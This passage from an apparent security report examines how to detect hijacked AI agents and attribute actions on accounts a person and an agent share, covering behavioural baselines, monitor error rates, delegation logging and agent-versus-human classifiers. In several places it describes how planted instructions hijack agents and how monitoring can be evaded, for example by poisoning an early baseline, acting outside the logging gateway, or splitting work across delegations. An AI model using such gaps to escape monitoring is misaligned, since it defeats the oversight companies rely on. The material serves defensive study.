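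Keying the baseline to the agent's name is the simplest choice, but the baseline will again mix different kinds of activity if the agent has more than one job. Suppose three quarters of the lawyer's requests are quick questions, for which the agent opens an average of 5 files (standard deviation 2), and the rest are contract reviews, for which it opens an average of 400 (standard deviation 100). Across all runs, the mean is 104 and the standard deviation is 178. If a planted instruction in one of the files makes the agent open 300 files while answering a quick question, that run is only 1.1 standard deviations above the overall mean. Against a baseline of quick questions alone, it would be almost 150 standard deviations above the mean.

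Keeping a separate baseline for each task solves this but leaves very little data for each one. A weekly report, for example, runs only twice in two weeks. If the software includes the run it is scoring in its average and standard deviation, the highest possible score among n runs is (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten runs. With a threshold of 3, a weekly report could not trigger an alarm until its eleventh week, whatever the agent did. Leaving out the scored run removes this limit, but a standard deviation from three or four runs is very imprecise. Someone also has to sort requests into tasks, which is easy for scheduled reports but hard for an assistant that takes free-form instructions.

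A separate baseline for each version of an agent may work better, because a new model, a reworded prompt or an added tool can change every run overnight, and people seldom change that suddenly. If an update makes the lawyer's agent open 900 files for the same review, each run scores 5 on the old baseline until the software adapts. An update that makes the agent more efficient raises no alarm but may be riskier. If the agent now needs only 150 files but the threshold is still 700, an attacker who hijacks it could have it open another 550 without being detected by that threshold.

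The company could restart the baseline after each change, but if someone adjusts the prompt every week, a baseline that needs two weeks of data will never be complete. Some changes also come without a version number. The vendor may replace the model behind an agent, or the agent's own memory may change what it does. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studies memory-induced changes by comparing each parameter of an agent's tool calls with its values in five baseline runs.

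There is some evidence that unfamiliar tools disrupt detectors more than unfamiliar tasks do. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that use the record of an agent's tool calls to identify whether a planted instruction has taken it over. Tasks that were absent from the training data made no clear difference as long as the tools stayed the same. But as the share of tool calls that used a known tool fell from 100% to zero, the false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for a logistic regression on tool counts and general behaviour, and from 4.5% to 74% for a neural network that processed the sequence of calls.

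Much of the damage to the neural network arose because its training included no unknown tools, so its response to one was arbitrary. An easy fix, hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training, kept its false alarm rate between 5% and 7%. These detectors learned from labelled attacks across many runs, so the result may not carry over exactly to a baseline built from one agent's history. Still, it suggests that a new tool is a better reason to restart a baseline than a new task.

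Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, propose a separate baseline for each delegation, the grant of authority under which an agent works. Their software would list the combinations of tool, action, resource type and sensitivity that appear early in the delegation. It would flag any serious later addition to the list, such as sharing data outside the company, if nobody had approved wider authority.

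In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the fourth quarter's sales. The agent reads a sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database, which is reasonable. It then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. Each step may be within the user's permissions, but the last two go beyond what the delegation had previously involved.

This method needs no weeks of history, and a change of model matters less, because it compares the agent's actions with earlier ones in the same piece of work. Its weak point is the early phase. If the first document the agent opens contains a planted instruction, the harmful actions may become part of the baseline. An agent that discovers halfway through that it has a legitimate need for another database will also raise a flag. Mishra and Sharad say the flag doesn't show which of these causes is behind it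 and is meant only to bring the expansion to someone's attention. They sketch the detector but don't test it. Their experiments measure other things, such as how well their records let an investigator reassemble everything done under one delegation. The method can't work where the agent uses the lawyer's ordinary login and the logs record no delegation.

### Agents that are gone in an hour, or never do the same thing twice

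Many agents run a single job and finish before a baseline can form. A company can still apply fixed rules to them or compare them with other agents in the same role. Comparison works best when the agents come from a common template. It also requires keeping records of their behaviour after they finish, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agent frameworks don't maintain baselines across sessions. According to the survey, no baseline will reveal a backdoor in a model's weights before its trigger appears, because the agent behaves normally until then.

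Mishra and Sharad note that, even for the same request, an agent may use different tools in a different order from one run to the next, go back after a failure, or start other agents to help. This is a serious problem for the sequence models that worked on Unix commands, because an unusual order of steps may mean nothing. The set of files and systems an agent uses probably varies less than the order, at least if its job is narrow. For a long-lived general assistant that drafts letters in the morning and analyses accounts in the afternoon, "normal" may include almost everything its owner can reach.

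Simple counts give some indication of whether an agent has been hijacked. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic agent runs, includes a deliberately crude test that uses six features of each run, including its length, any external web addresses and the number of suspicious words. The test flagged 88% of the runs in which an attacker took over the agent completely, but only 23% of those in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction after a delay and 8% of those in which it obeyed only partly. The missed cases are probably closer to the ones that worry investigators, in which the agent does most of its real job and a little of something else.

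### What Exabeam and Securonix sell

UEBA vendors have begun to sell versions of their software for agents. Exabeam calls its product Agent Behavior Analytics and says it is the first vendor of SIEM software (which collects and searches a company's security logs) to offer behavioural analytics for agent activity. Securonix calls its version Agent and Entity Behavior Analytics, or AEBA. The details below about both products come from the companies themselves.

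Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a 2026 white paper, describes alerts for events such as a user's first use of an agent's tool, an abnormal volume of AI requests, and attempts at prompt injection. Most baselines take about 14 days to form, though some rules may need 7 or 28 days and others need no baseline. Rules that need a baseline produce no alerts until it is ready, which may never happen for agents that run for only hours or days. The company calls this a "known gap".

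Exabeam says its product works best when an agent has its own user account. Existing UEBA rules then apply to it without modification. The company is less confident about agents that borrow credentials. One agent may use an API key for the code repository, a service account for the database and an OAuth token for cloud services, and the software will treat these as three unrelated entities. The agent's history is then split across three baselines, whereas the lawyer's account combines two actors in one. Exabeam says it is still researching and developing ways to link the credentials to a single agent and to distinguish human behaviour from an agent's, so the white paper offers no finished solution for a login that a person and an agent share.

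Exabeam's three attack scenarios are illustrations rather than customer cases. In the one closest to insider misconduct, an employee reconfigures a support-ticket agent to send customer data outside the company. Exabeam expects to detect the larger queries and unfamiliar destination by comparing the agent's activity with its own baseline. That is plausible for an agent with regular tasks and its own account, but the comparison would show only that the agent's behavior had changed. Identifying the employee would require a record of who edited the configuration.

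Securonix's claims are more general. In *AEBA*, Hunt, the company's chief product officer, describes an agent that normally reads a few internal documents and prepares summaries for one team. If it starts retrieving far more data, using unfamiliar tools or working at odd times, the software should alert an analyst. Hunt acknowledges that such a change may mean misuse, compromise, a drifting configuration or a legitimate new use. He doesn't explain how the software would handle an agent that never settles into a pattern.

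Neither company gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so these documents don't show how well either product works.

### Measured error rates

No published study appears to have measured how often behaviour analytics miss misconduct, or raise false alarms, on accounts that a person and an agent share. The worked example shows what a z-score on one daily total would do under the example's assumptions. Real products combine many scores, and some would surely do better, but how much better is unknown.

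The closest measurements come from Abbasi and colleagues, whose detectors had an easier task because every record was already known to be an agent's. They audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then calculated how their own detectors would perform if only 20 runs in 1,000 were attacks. Their logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would rank a random attack above a random harmless run about 88% of the time. At the lower attack rate, it would catch about 15 of the 20 attacks and raise about 188 false alarms, so fewer than 8% of its alerts would be genuine. Their neural network would do better, with 24% of its alerts genuine, but it would miss about a third of the attacks.

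The regression's precision also depended on the mix of harmless runs. It was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. A company whose employees give agents unusual but legitimate work might see precision closer to the lower figure.

None of the detectors trained on the AgentDrift data did better than chance on AgentDojo, a second benchmark. One of them reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the researchers trained and tested it on AgentDojo, so the task was learnable. Abbasi and colleagues found that both benchmarks contain superficial clues, such as fixed attack phrases, and a detector may learn these instead of how a hijacked agent behaves. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a company's own agents.

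One method in the study, Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor, did transfer. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The method needs no baseline, so it should suit short-lived agents and varied work. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, though Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark, so the figure may overstate its performance. At a 2% attack rate, most of its alerts would still be false. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, 32% would be genuine on AgentDojo and about 5% on AgentDrift.

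To use such a monitor on the lawyer's account, a company would need her request to the agent and a list of the agent's actions. The file server's log doesn't include the request or any way to tell the agent's actions from hers.

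## Why complete audit logs can still leave the actor unknown

When a lawyer's AI agent uses her account, the file server's log may have an unaltered entry for every file opened. An investigator could still be unable to tell which files she opened and which the agent did. Collecting more logs of the same kind wouldn't help, because most of them also don't record whether the person or the agent acted.

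### What the ordinary records contain

An audit log lists the actions users took in a system. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces NIST's standard list of what each entry should establish: the type of event, the time, the place, the source, the outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. The 02:14 entry can include all six, since it records a successful export from the customer database at 02:14, from a known network address, by the sales manager's account. CSF Tools' *03.03.02* gives a nearly identical list from another NIST publication, whose previous version also required that users' actions "can be uniquely traced to those users". A company could meet that requirement by giving each employee an account that no other person or software used.

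Besides an account name, the identity field in CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud business AWS, can include the role the user had taken on, the access key, the session's start time and whether the user had passed a second login check, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. Nearly all of this describes the credential and how someone obtained it. If a developer passes the second check and then lets an agent use her session, the agent's calls would presumably be logged as having passed that check, just as her own are.

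Some optional fields record delegation. One holds the account number of an outside supplier to whom a customer has granted temporary access. In AWS's example, the entry shows the supplier's number beside a role called Alice, so a reader can tell that the supplier acted with Alice's role. The field appears only for such suppliers, so an agent that Alice runs with her own key would leave an entry with only her name.

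Products format their logs differently, so many companies convert the entries to a shared schema of field names and meanings, such as the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF). According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, OCSF version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added support for AI operations. lmodel's *Class*, a published copy of that part of the schema, lists two fields, one describing the model and the other describing the communication, including the protocol, client and session. Neither identifies the authority under which the model acted. OCSF also has an "Agent" object, but in lmodel's copy this means a monitoring program installed on a computer.

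*AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, shows how to fit AI agents into the OCSF schema. Its sample entries put the agent in the user field, so an investigator can see that CustomerServiceAgent queried the customer table. A free-text field gives the reason as "User requested customer information", but the entry doesn't identify that user.

A distributed trace follows one request through all the programs that handle it. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, each step has its own identifier, the identifier of the step that led to it, and start and end times. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the web standard for passing this information between programs, uses a header with four fields: a version number, the trace's identifier, the calling step's identifier and a set of flags. An engineer can use these to see that a reporting tool called a database, for example, but none of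 the fields identifies a user or the authority for the request. Traces are also often incomplete, because many programs record only a sample of requests to save processing and storage.

### Two assignments, one log

In June 2026, Mishra and Sharad proved that records like these can't, in general, show which delegation an action belonged to. Suppose the sales manager asks her agent to compile the weekly report and to remove duplicate customer records. Each job is a separate delegation, and the agent may work on both in the same minute. A log entry shows the account, the action and the table, but not which job the action was for.

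In their notation, E is the set of logged events. The log supplies each event's attributes, attr, such as the actor, action, resource, outcome and time. Traces supply R_causal, the links between an event and the events it caused. What the investigator wants is R_auth, which matches each event to the delegation that authorised it. The proposition is:

If attr does not encode delegation membership, two different assignments R_auth ≠ R′_auth exist that produce the same (E, R_causal, attr).

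The proof takes four steps:

1. Treat logging as a function F that turns what happened into what the investigator can observe: F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr), where D is the set of delegations. The function drops R_auth.
2. Take any log with at least two events, and suppose there were two delegations, d₁ and d₂.
3. Choose some of the events, but not all, and assign them to d₁ and the rest to d₂. Then choose a different set of events for d₁ and assign the rest to d₂ again.
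4. The two assignments differ, but F gives the same output for both. No method that works only from that output can return the right answer in both cases.

The number of ways to assign events to delegations grows quickly with the number of events. If two delegations each authorised at least one event, n events can be assigned in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is 62 for six events and more than a million for twenty.

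Mishra and Sharad illustrate the result with six events from an agent working under two delegations at once. The agent uses Drive for files, Slack for chat and Confluence for internal web pages.

| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a Drive file | A |
| 2 | Reads a Slack channel | B |
| 3 | Reads a second Drive file | A |
| 4 | Reads a Confluence page | B |
| 5 | Posts to Slack | B |
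| 6 | Writes to Drive | A |

The two proposed ways to divide the events, by trace or by tool (Drive versus everything else), give the same result in the printed example. Every Drive action is in trace A and every other action is in trace B, so both rules assign events 1, 3 and 6 to the first delegation.

The example is easily repaired by assigning events 1, 2 and 5 to the first delegation and events 3, 4 and 6 to the second, which fits the log equally well. If the first Drive file lists employees' pay, the difference matters a great deal, because the job that read the file also posted to Slack under this assignment, but not when the events are divided by trace. The mistake in the example doesn't affect the proof, which works for any two different sets of events.

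A second example in the paper has no such problem. An agent makes five calls to a document store and Slack in quick succession, and each call has its own trace. Grouping the calls by time gives one job, by tool gives two, and by trace gives five.

### How much the proof establishes

The proposition follows almost immediately from its assumption. If the log omits the delegation and nothing in it depends on the delegation, nobody can recover the delegation from the log alone. The paper's more useful observation is that common log formats and traces satisfy this assumption. If each entry carried a reliable delegation identifier, F would no longer drop R_auth and step 4 would fail. The result therefore shows what a log has to contain, not that attribution is impossible.

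The proof also treats every assignment as possible and gives none of them a probability. An investigator usually knows more. If the manager had given the agent only one job that week, its actions could belong only to that job. If the permission for the weekly report covered only the sales tables, and the system enforced that limit, a change to a customer's address must have come from the other job. A file called "Q4 sales" probably belongs to the sales report. Mishra and Sharad would class the last inference as a heuristic, but some heuristics are accurate, and the proposition does not establish how often they fail.

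A company might instead attach a session or task identifier to every event, as GitHub does for Copilot. Mishra and Sharad reject this because agents that work together can produce separate sessions on different platforms, retries can split one job into several sessions, and a flat identifier can't show that one agent passed authority to another. These are good practical objections, but they don't follow from the proposition, because a session identifier encodes some information about the delegation. It may be enough for an agent that does one job in one session.

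OpenTelemetry's tracing tools can also pass along any metadata a company adds, including a delegation identifier. Mishra and Sharad accept this as a way to carry the identifier, but argue that the company would still need rules about who may create identifiers, how sub-agents inherit them, and what a missing one means.

### The same argument for a person and an agent

Mishra and Sharad ask which delegation an agent was acting under, not whether an agent acted at all. The argument in the next two paragraphs is derived from their result but does not appear in their paper.

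Let h label each event "person" or "agent". Suppose the actor field holds only the account name, and no other field depends on which of the two acted. Logging is then a function G(E, attr, h) = (E, attr), which drops h just as F drops R_auth. Changing the label on any event leaves the log unchanged, so a log of n events fits 2ⁿ labellings. The entry for the 02:14 export, for example, would be the same whether a person or an agent ran it.

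Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of agent after reading the entry = odds before × P(entry | agent) / P(entry | person)

If the log entry would be identical whether the agent or the human made the export, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the entry doesn't change the odds. An investigator who knows that the agent makes 90% of the account's exports should put the chance that it made this one at 90%, both before and after reading the entry.

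The assumption of identical traces is less secure here than in the original proposition. Two jobs by the same agent run through the same software and may leave identical traces, but a person and an agent usually work at different speeds and often from different machines. The lawyer opens about 40 files a day and her agent about 400, so her account's daily total is evidence of who was working, even though the actor field is the same for both. This evidence gives only a probability, whereas a reliable actor field would identify the actor directly.

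*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving the agent a credential that identifies both it and the user, which would make it possible to add a log field showing whether the agent or the user acted.

AWS logs can distinguish some agents from the people whose credentials they use. AWS runs servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools. In a sample CloudTrail entry from AWS, a request to read a stored file comes through one of these servers. The entry lists the developer's role as the identity, as it would if she had read the file herself, but an extra field called "invokedBy" contains the server's name. AWS has also introduced two corresponding markers that access rules can check, so a company can let a developer delete files but block her agent from doing so with the same role. AWS's servers add the markers, and callers can't fake them.

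The same agent can often open a command line and call AWS directly with the developer's credentials, and AWS warns that those calls carry no marker. A marked entry is therefore strong evidence of an agent, but an unmarked one could come from the agent or the developer. The marker shows only that a call went through the server, not which agent made it or which job the agent was doing. Marked calls also appear in the log only if the company has turned on more detailed logging.

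A company that runs its own MCP server has to mark AI activity itself, which it can do by having the server attach a tag such as "AI" when it starts a session. CloudTrail records the tag in the entry for the start of the session, so an investigator has to use the session's name to link the tag to later calls. The tag is only as reliable as the server code that sets it.

### Recording the delegation when the agent acts

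Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, which is software that sits between an agent and its tools. It can be a library in the agent's program, a proxy for the agent's network traffic, or part of the tool's own service. The gateway intercepts each tool call, attaches a delegation identifier, translates the action into a common vocabulary and writes an event to the log. Downloading a file in one product and fetching a document in another both become "read", so an investigator can search activity across all the tools at once.

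Every event must have seven fields: the time, an event identifier, the delegation identifier, the person who delegated, the agent, the tool and the action. With these fields, the log would show that the agent made the 02:14 export for the manager, and whether the export was part of the weekly report or the clean-up of duplicates.

The gateway creates the delegation identifiers and ties each one to an authenticated person or service. It treats anything the agent supplies as a hint and uses its own value if the two conflict. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could attribute its actions to someone else's job. If the gateway can't determine the delegation, it records "unknown" instead of leaving the field blank.

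If the manager's agent hands part of the report to another agent, the second agent's events can carry a new delegation identifier and, in a separate field, the identifier of the parent delegation. An investigator can follow these links to collect everything done under the original grant, even when the sub-agent ran on a different platform and left separate traces. This search depends on the parent field, which is optional in the schema.

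In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses an add-on to call an outside service and gets back sensitive data. Without a record linking the two agents, the log shows B's call but not that A started the task. The paper suggests measuring a log by the fraction of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain.

*SARC* proposes recording the entire chain in every entry, along with the permissions shared by everyone in it. This would make each entry longer, but the chain would remain available if the parent's record were lost.

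Mishra and Sharad's test for widening scope flags serious new combinations of tool, action and data under a delegation. It can run on the gateway's events, including those of sub-agents, and needs only metadata, so the company doesn't have to store prompts or file contents. But it doesn't measure volume. If the manager's agent reads confidential customer records every week, reading all 6,000 at once adds no new combination. The test would flag the 02:14 export only if something else about it was new, such as a recipient outside the company.

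*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a much fuller log that records the instruction behind each call, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the result of any policy check. This would help an investigator work out why the agent made the export, a question Mishra and Sharad deliberately leave open in their model. The log would also contain what employees ask their agents and what the agents read, so *Authorization Architectures* suggests encrypting selected fields and limiting who may read the log and for what purpose.

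### The simulation

Mishra and Sharad tested how badly existing methods perform without a delegation identifier by simulating 10,000 users and 100,000 agents with access to a million files, 1,000 code repositories and 100 chat channels. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel, then combines the results. In the second, agents start other agents and pass authority to them. In the third, an agent fails, backtracks and tries again. Between 60% and 80% of events carried a trace identifier.

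They compared three ways of regrouping the events by delegation:

- Trace-only grouping puts events with the same trace identifier together and falls back on session or task identifiers where there is no trace.
- Time-window grouping joins events that occur within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other. The results use whichever window did best for each workflow.
- The hybrid starts from traces and sessions, then merges groups that are close in time and match on user, agent and tool. It approximates what security teams do now.

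The table shows the median share of a delegation's events that each method recovered, with the 5th percentile in brackets. The last column shows the median number of unconnected pieces that the traces split a delegation into.

| Workflow | Trace-only | Time window | Hybrid | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) | 35 |
| Agents starting agents | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 1 |
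| Trial and error | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) | 55 |

These figures follow the paper's results table. Its text disagrees in places and attributes the 79% to the hybrid.

Trace-only grouping failed in two workflows because a single job left dozens of unconnected traces, and the method treated each as a separate job. An investigator who relied on it would typically have found about one in twenty of the actions taken under the delegation.

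The other two methods have near-perfect recall, but recall measures only how many of a delegation's events end up in the right group. It ignores any events from other delegations in the same group, so a method that put all the company's events into one group would score 100%. The time-window and hybrid methods may also be grouping unrelated events, though to a lesser extent, and the paper reports no precision figures to check this. Wrongly included events could lead someone investigating the sales manager to attribute another job's data theft to hers.

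Mishra and Sharad also report each method's "ambiguity", which they define as the number of groupings consistent with the records. In the second workflow, the median is 1 for trace-only grouping, 10,856 for time windows and 107,718 for the hybrid. (The paper's text instead attributes the 10,856 to trace-only grouping.) These numbers are hard to interpret because, by that definition, ambiguity should depend on the log and not on the method, so the figures must measure something narrower. A low score also doesn't indicate accuracy, since trace-only grouping has a median ambiguity of 1 for parallel reads, where it recovers 6% of events.

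The second workflow was meant to show how sub-agents fragment the record, but in the simulation each of its delegations left a single connected trace, so trace-only grouping did very well there. Mishra and Sharad call this a coincidence of the set-up. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about sub-agents on separate platforms, where the parent links should be most valuable.

The gateway recovered 100% of events in every workflow, but the study's design guaranteed this because the researchers took the correct answers from the gateway's own records and counted only the events it covered. They acknowledge this and say the purpose was to measure the other methods.

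Coverage in the simulation was 80%, and each delegation had at least 20 calls. If each call independently had an 80% chance of passing through the gateway, a delegation with 20 calls would have a complete record only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 95% coverage, the figure would be 36%.

Mishra and Sharad measured the added storage and delay in a smaller test, with about 70,000 events from real tool calls. The average event grew from 341 bytes to 588. At ten million events a day, that would add about 2.5 gigabytes daily. The gateway delayed a typical call by 0.01 milliseconds and added 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. The researchers expect both the added storage and the delay to be higher in a large deployment.

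Searches were simpler to write with the identifier but ran at about the same speed. By the researchers' count, questions that took 6 to 14 query operations without it took 1 to 3 with it. The researchers did not time analysts at work.

### Actions outside the gateway

An employee can avoid the gateway by using a personal device or a tool that isn't connected to it. The company may notice that an expected tool is missing from the records, but it won't learn what she did outside the gateway.

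An insider can also split the work across delegations. Mishra and Sharad describe one who creates ten delegations that each read one sensitive document, and an eleventh that shares the contents outside the company. No single delegation looks alarming. But the events still identify the same person, so a search by person would bring them together, and a burst of short delegations is itself unusual.

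An account that a person and an agent share poses a different problem, because the person's own actions don't go through the gateway either. The database's log lists everything the account did, and the gateway's log lists only what it intercepted from the agent. If the 02:14 export appears in both, the agent made it. If it appears only in the database's log, the manager may have made it, or the agent may have reached the database by another route. Leaving thieves aside, the chance that it was the agent is:

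P(agent | no gateway record) = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)]

Here a is the agent's share of the account's exports, and c is the share of the agent's exports that the gateway covers. If coverage is 95% and the agent and the manager each make half the exports, the chance that the agent made an export with no gateway record is about 5%, so the missing record is fairly strong evidence that the manager made it. If the agent makes 95% of the exports, the chance rises to 49%. A missing gateway record is therefore weaker evidence that a person acted when an agent does more of the work under their login.

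A company can bring c close to 1 by blocking every route from its agents to its tools except the gateway, but only for agents it knows about. If the manager built an agent on an outside platform using her own key, the gateway would have no record of its exports, and the database's log would attribute them all to her.

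## Telling an agent from a person by the traces each leaves

When a log doesn't record whether a person or an agent acted, an investigator may still be able to infer it from how the actor worked. A person moves a mouse, hesitates and mistypes, whereas an agent may fill in a form within milliseconds, then pause while the model picks the next step. The website, the employee's computer and the application's log each capture different traces, so what the investigator can see depends on which of them they check.

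### What a website can observe

Suppose the sales manager's customer database is a web application. The application can collect four types of evidence about who or what is using her login.

The first trace is available before the page loads, when the browser and the server set up an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. The browser's opening message lists the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference, and different networking software sends different lists. Each request then carries HTTP headers, short lines of text that give the browser's name, the preferred language and the reason for the request. The server can also measure the time between requests, and a script in the page can record mouse movements, clicks, key presses and scrolling.

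Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, collected all four on a website they built for the purpose. They ran six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern) 30 times each through seven pages with small tasks, such as submitting an email address or finding a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three conventional web crawlers, which fetch pages by following links, made 30 visits each. The researchers then trained a classifier made of 200 randomised decision trees, holding back one run of each type at a time for testing.

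The table shows how well each type of evidence worked alone. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2PR / (P + R), which is 1 when the classifier makes no mistakes.

| Evidence | Overall accuracy | F1 for people | F1 for the Gemini agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between requests | 85.7% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| TLS | 76.7% | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| HTTP headers | 82.0% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Mouse, keyboard and page events | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

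Combining all four also gave 100%. The crawlers don't run page scripts, so they left no mouse or keyboard events, and the perfect scores therefore cover only the agents and the people. Network evidence and timing identified the crawlers almost perfectly.

In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no real browser would produce. AutoGen usually identified its browser as Edge in one header and as an automated version of Chrome in another. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical network traces, so the classifier never recognised Gemini from TLS or headers. However, the three agents moved the mouse and pressed keys differently.

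Results elsewhere will probably be worse. With only 30 human sessions, the true rate of mistaking a person for an agent could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence, even if the classifier made no mistakes on them. The people also browsed on the researchers' laptop, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features that could identify the machine or network, the TLS score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The mouse and keyboard score stayed at 1.00, but those features included which pages the visitor had opened, and four of the agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. That difference may not appear when agents use a customer database.

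The classifier also performs worse early in a session. After three requests, its F1 averaged just over 60%, and it relied mostly on TLS and header data because the visitor had hardly used the mouse or keyboard yet. A site trying to stop an export within the first few seconds would have much weaker evidence than an investigator reviewing the whole session.

### An agent in the employee's own browser

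Network evidence should be least useful when the agent works inside the employee's usual browser, since both then send the same TLS lists and much the same headers from the same address. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven agents 1,000 times each on a test site where the tasks were booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Several of the agents run on the user's own machine, including Claude for Chrome and the AI browsers Atlas and Comet. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

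The researchers recorded each browser's fingerprint, meaning properties such as its fonts, screen size and time zone. The classifier's F1 was 0.82 using only the fingerprint and 0.999 using only typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour.

All the agents made the pointer jump directly to its target and clicked at once. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT's agent pasted whole pieces of text into fields. Agents that did press keys left an average of less than 10 milliseconds between them, far less than any person, and their gaps varied much less than people's. People also often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

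Behaviour was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. That score is an average that also counts cases in which the classifier confused one agent with another, so it doesn't show how often the classifier mistook a person for an agent. Adding browser fingerprints raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the students used their own computers and the agents used the laboratory's, so no person shared a fingerprint with an agent. An agent working on the manager's laptop would share the manager's fingerprint, and most of that improvement would probably disappear.

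Existing defences did much worse than the researchers' classifier. Cloudflare's free bot protection fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves.

Older detectors probably struggle with AI agents partly because they were trained only to tell people from bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four standard classifiers on that task, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Three classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human, and the fourth classified all of them as bots. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category and trained on examples of it, their classifiers recognised every agent session in the test data.

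The human data came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. The agents did other tasks, such as filling in forms and reading Wikipedia. The result held when the researchers removed features linked to typing and scrolling, which the CAPTCHA sessions lacked. But different systems recorded the human and agent sessions, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

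All these studies classify sessions with a single actor. On a shared account, the manager might log in, ask an agent in her browser to find some customers, and then take over the mouse to make the export herself. A classifier that labels the whole session "agent" would misattribute the export, even if it was right about most of the activity. In the FP-Agent tests, accuracy levelled off after about a minute with browser fingerprints and about three minutes with behaviour alone, so a brief change of actor would be hard to detect. To determine who made the export, the site would need to keep the mouse and keyboard events around it.

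Employees who use a touchscreen, dictation or other assistive software may also click without moving a mouse, or enter text in one burst. The comparison groups were mainly students and CAPTCHA solvers, so the error rate for these employees is unknown. It could be high enough that using the method as evidence against them would be unfair.

### Recognising the model behind the agent

If the manager's agent uses one model and the 02:14 session came from another, the session is more likely to have been run by a thief's agent. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website can identify an agent's model from what the agent does on the page. Fourteen models answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, with two sets of tasks on each site. All used the same harness, the software that passes browser screenshots to the model and turns its choices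 into clicks. A script on each page recorded the actions, and the researchers reduced each session to 41 features, such as the time between clicks, how far the agent scrolled and how often it followed links.

The classifier's average F1 was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks, while random guessing would score about 7%. The most recognisable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, reached about 96% on the Wikipedia tasks. Timing was the most useful clue, especially how much the gaps between actions varied. F1 rose during a session, from 27% after 10 events to 72% after 100.

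These scores depend on training the classifier on the same harnesses, tasks and models it will be used on. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, although training on both restored F1 to between 74% and 81%. Training on one set of tasks and testing on the other from the same site gave an F1 of only 41% to 56%. The classifier was usually only moderately better than chance at recognising that a session came from a model not in its training data, and for Seed-2.0-Lite it was worse than chance on three of the four task sets.

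Lugoloobi and colleagues assume the visitor is already known to be an agent, so their classifier can't determine whether the manager made the export. If it identified a different model from the one her agent uses, that would be useful evidence only if it had been trained on her agent's harness doing similar work. A match would be even weaker evidence, because thousands of people may use the same model. Identifying the agent's owner would require other records, such as the model provider's.

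### What the employee's computer can show

Monitoring software on a laptop can detect which programs are running, which program started which, and where they connect. It can also find installed agents and their configuration files. Canale and Soulis make a general argument that a detector also needs the names of the programs or of the services they contact, and they base their test with behavioural twins on it.

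They describe a running program p by two sets of features:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections, and ι(p) is identity, such as the product's name or the service it contacts. Programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Any detector f that uses only β must then give the same answer for both:

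f(a) = f(b)

If an agent and an ordinary script leave traces that a detector can't tell apart, the detector will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script. For example, the agent might ask a language model for instructions every five seconds and run a command after each reply, while the script contacts a public software library every five seconds and runs the same commands.

The argument is true by definition, as the paper acknowledges. Its practical importance depends on how many harmless programs come close to being twins. A developer's computer has many, because installing a software package or building a program also involves connecting to a remote service and running commands.

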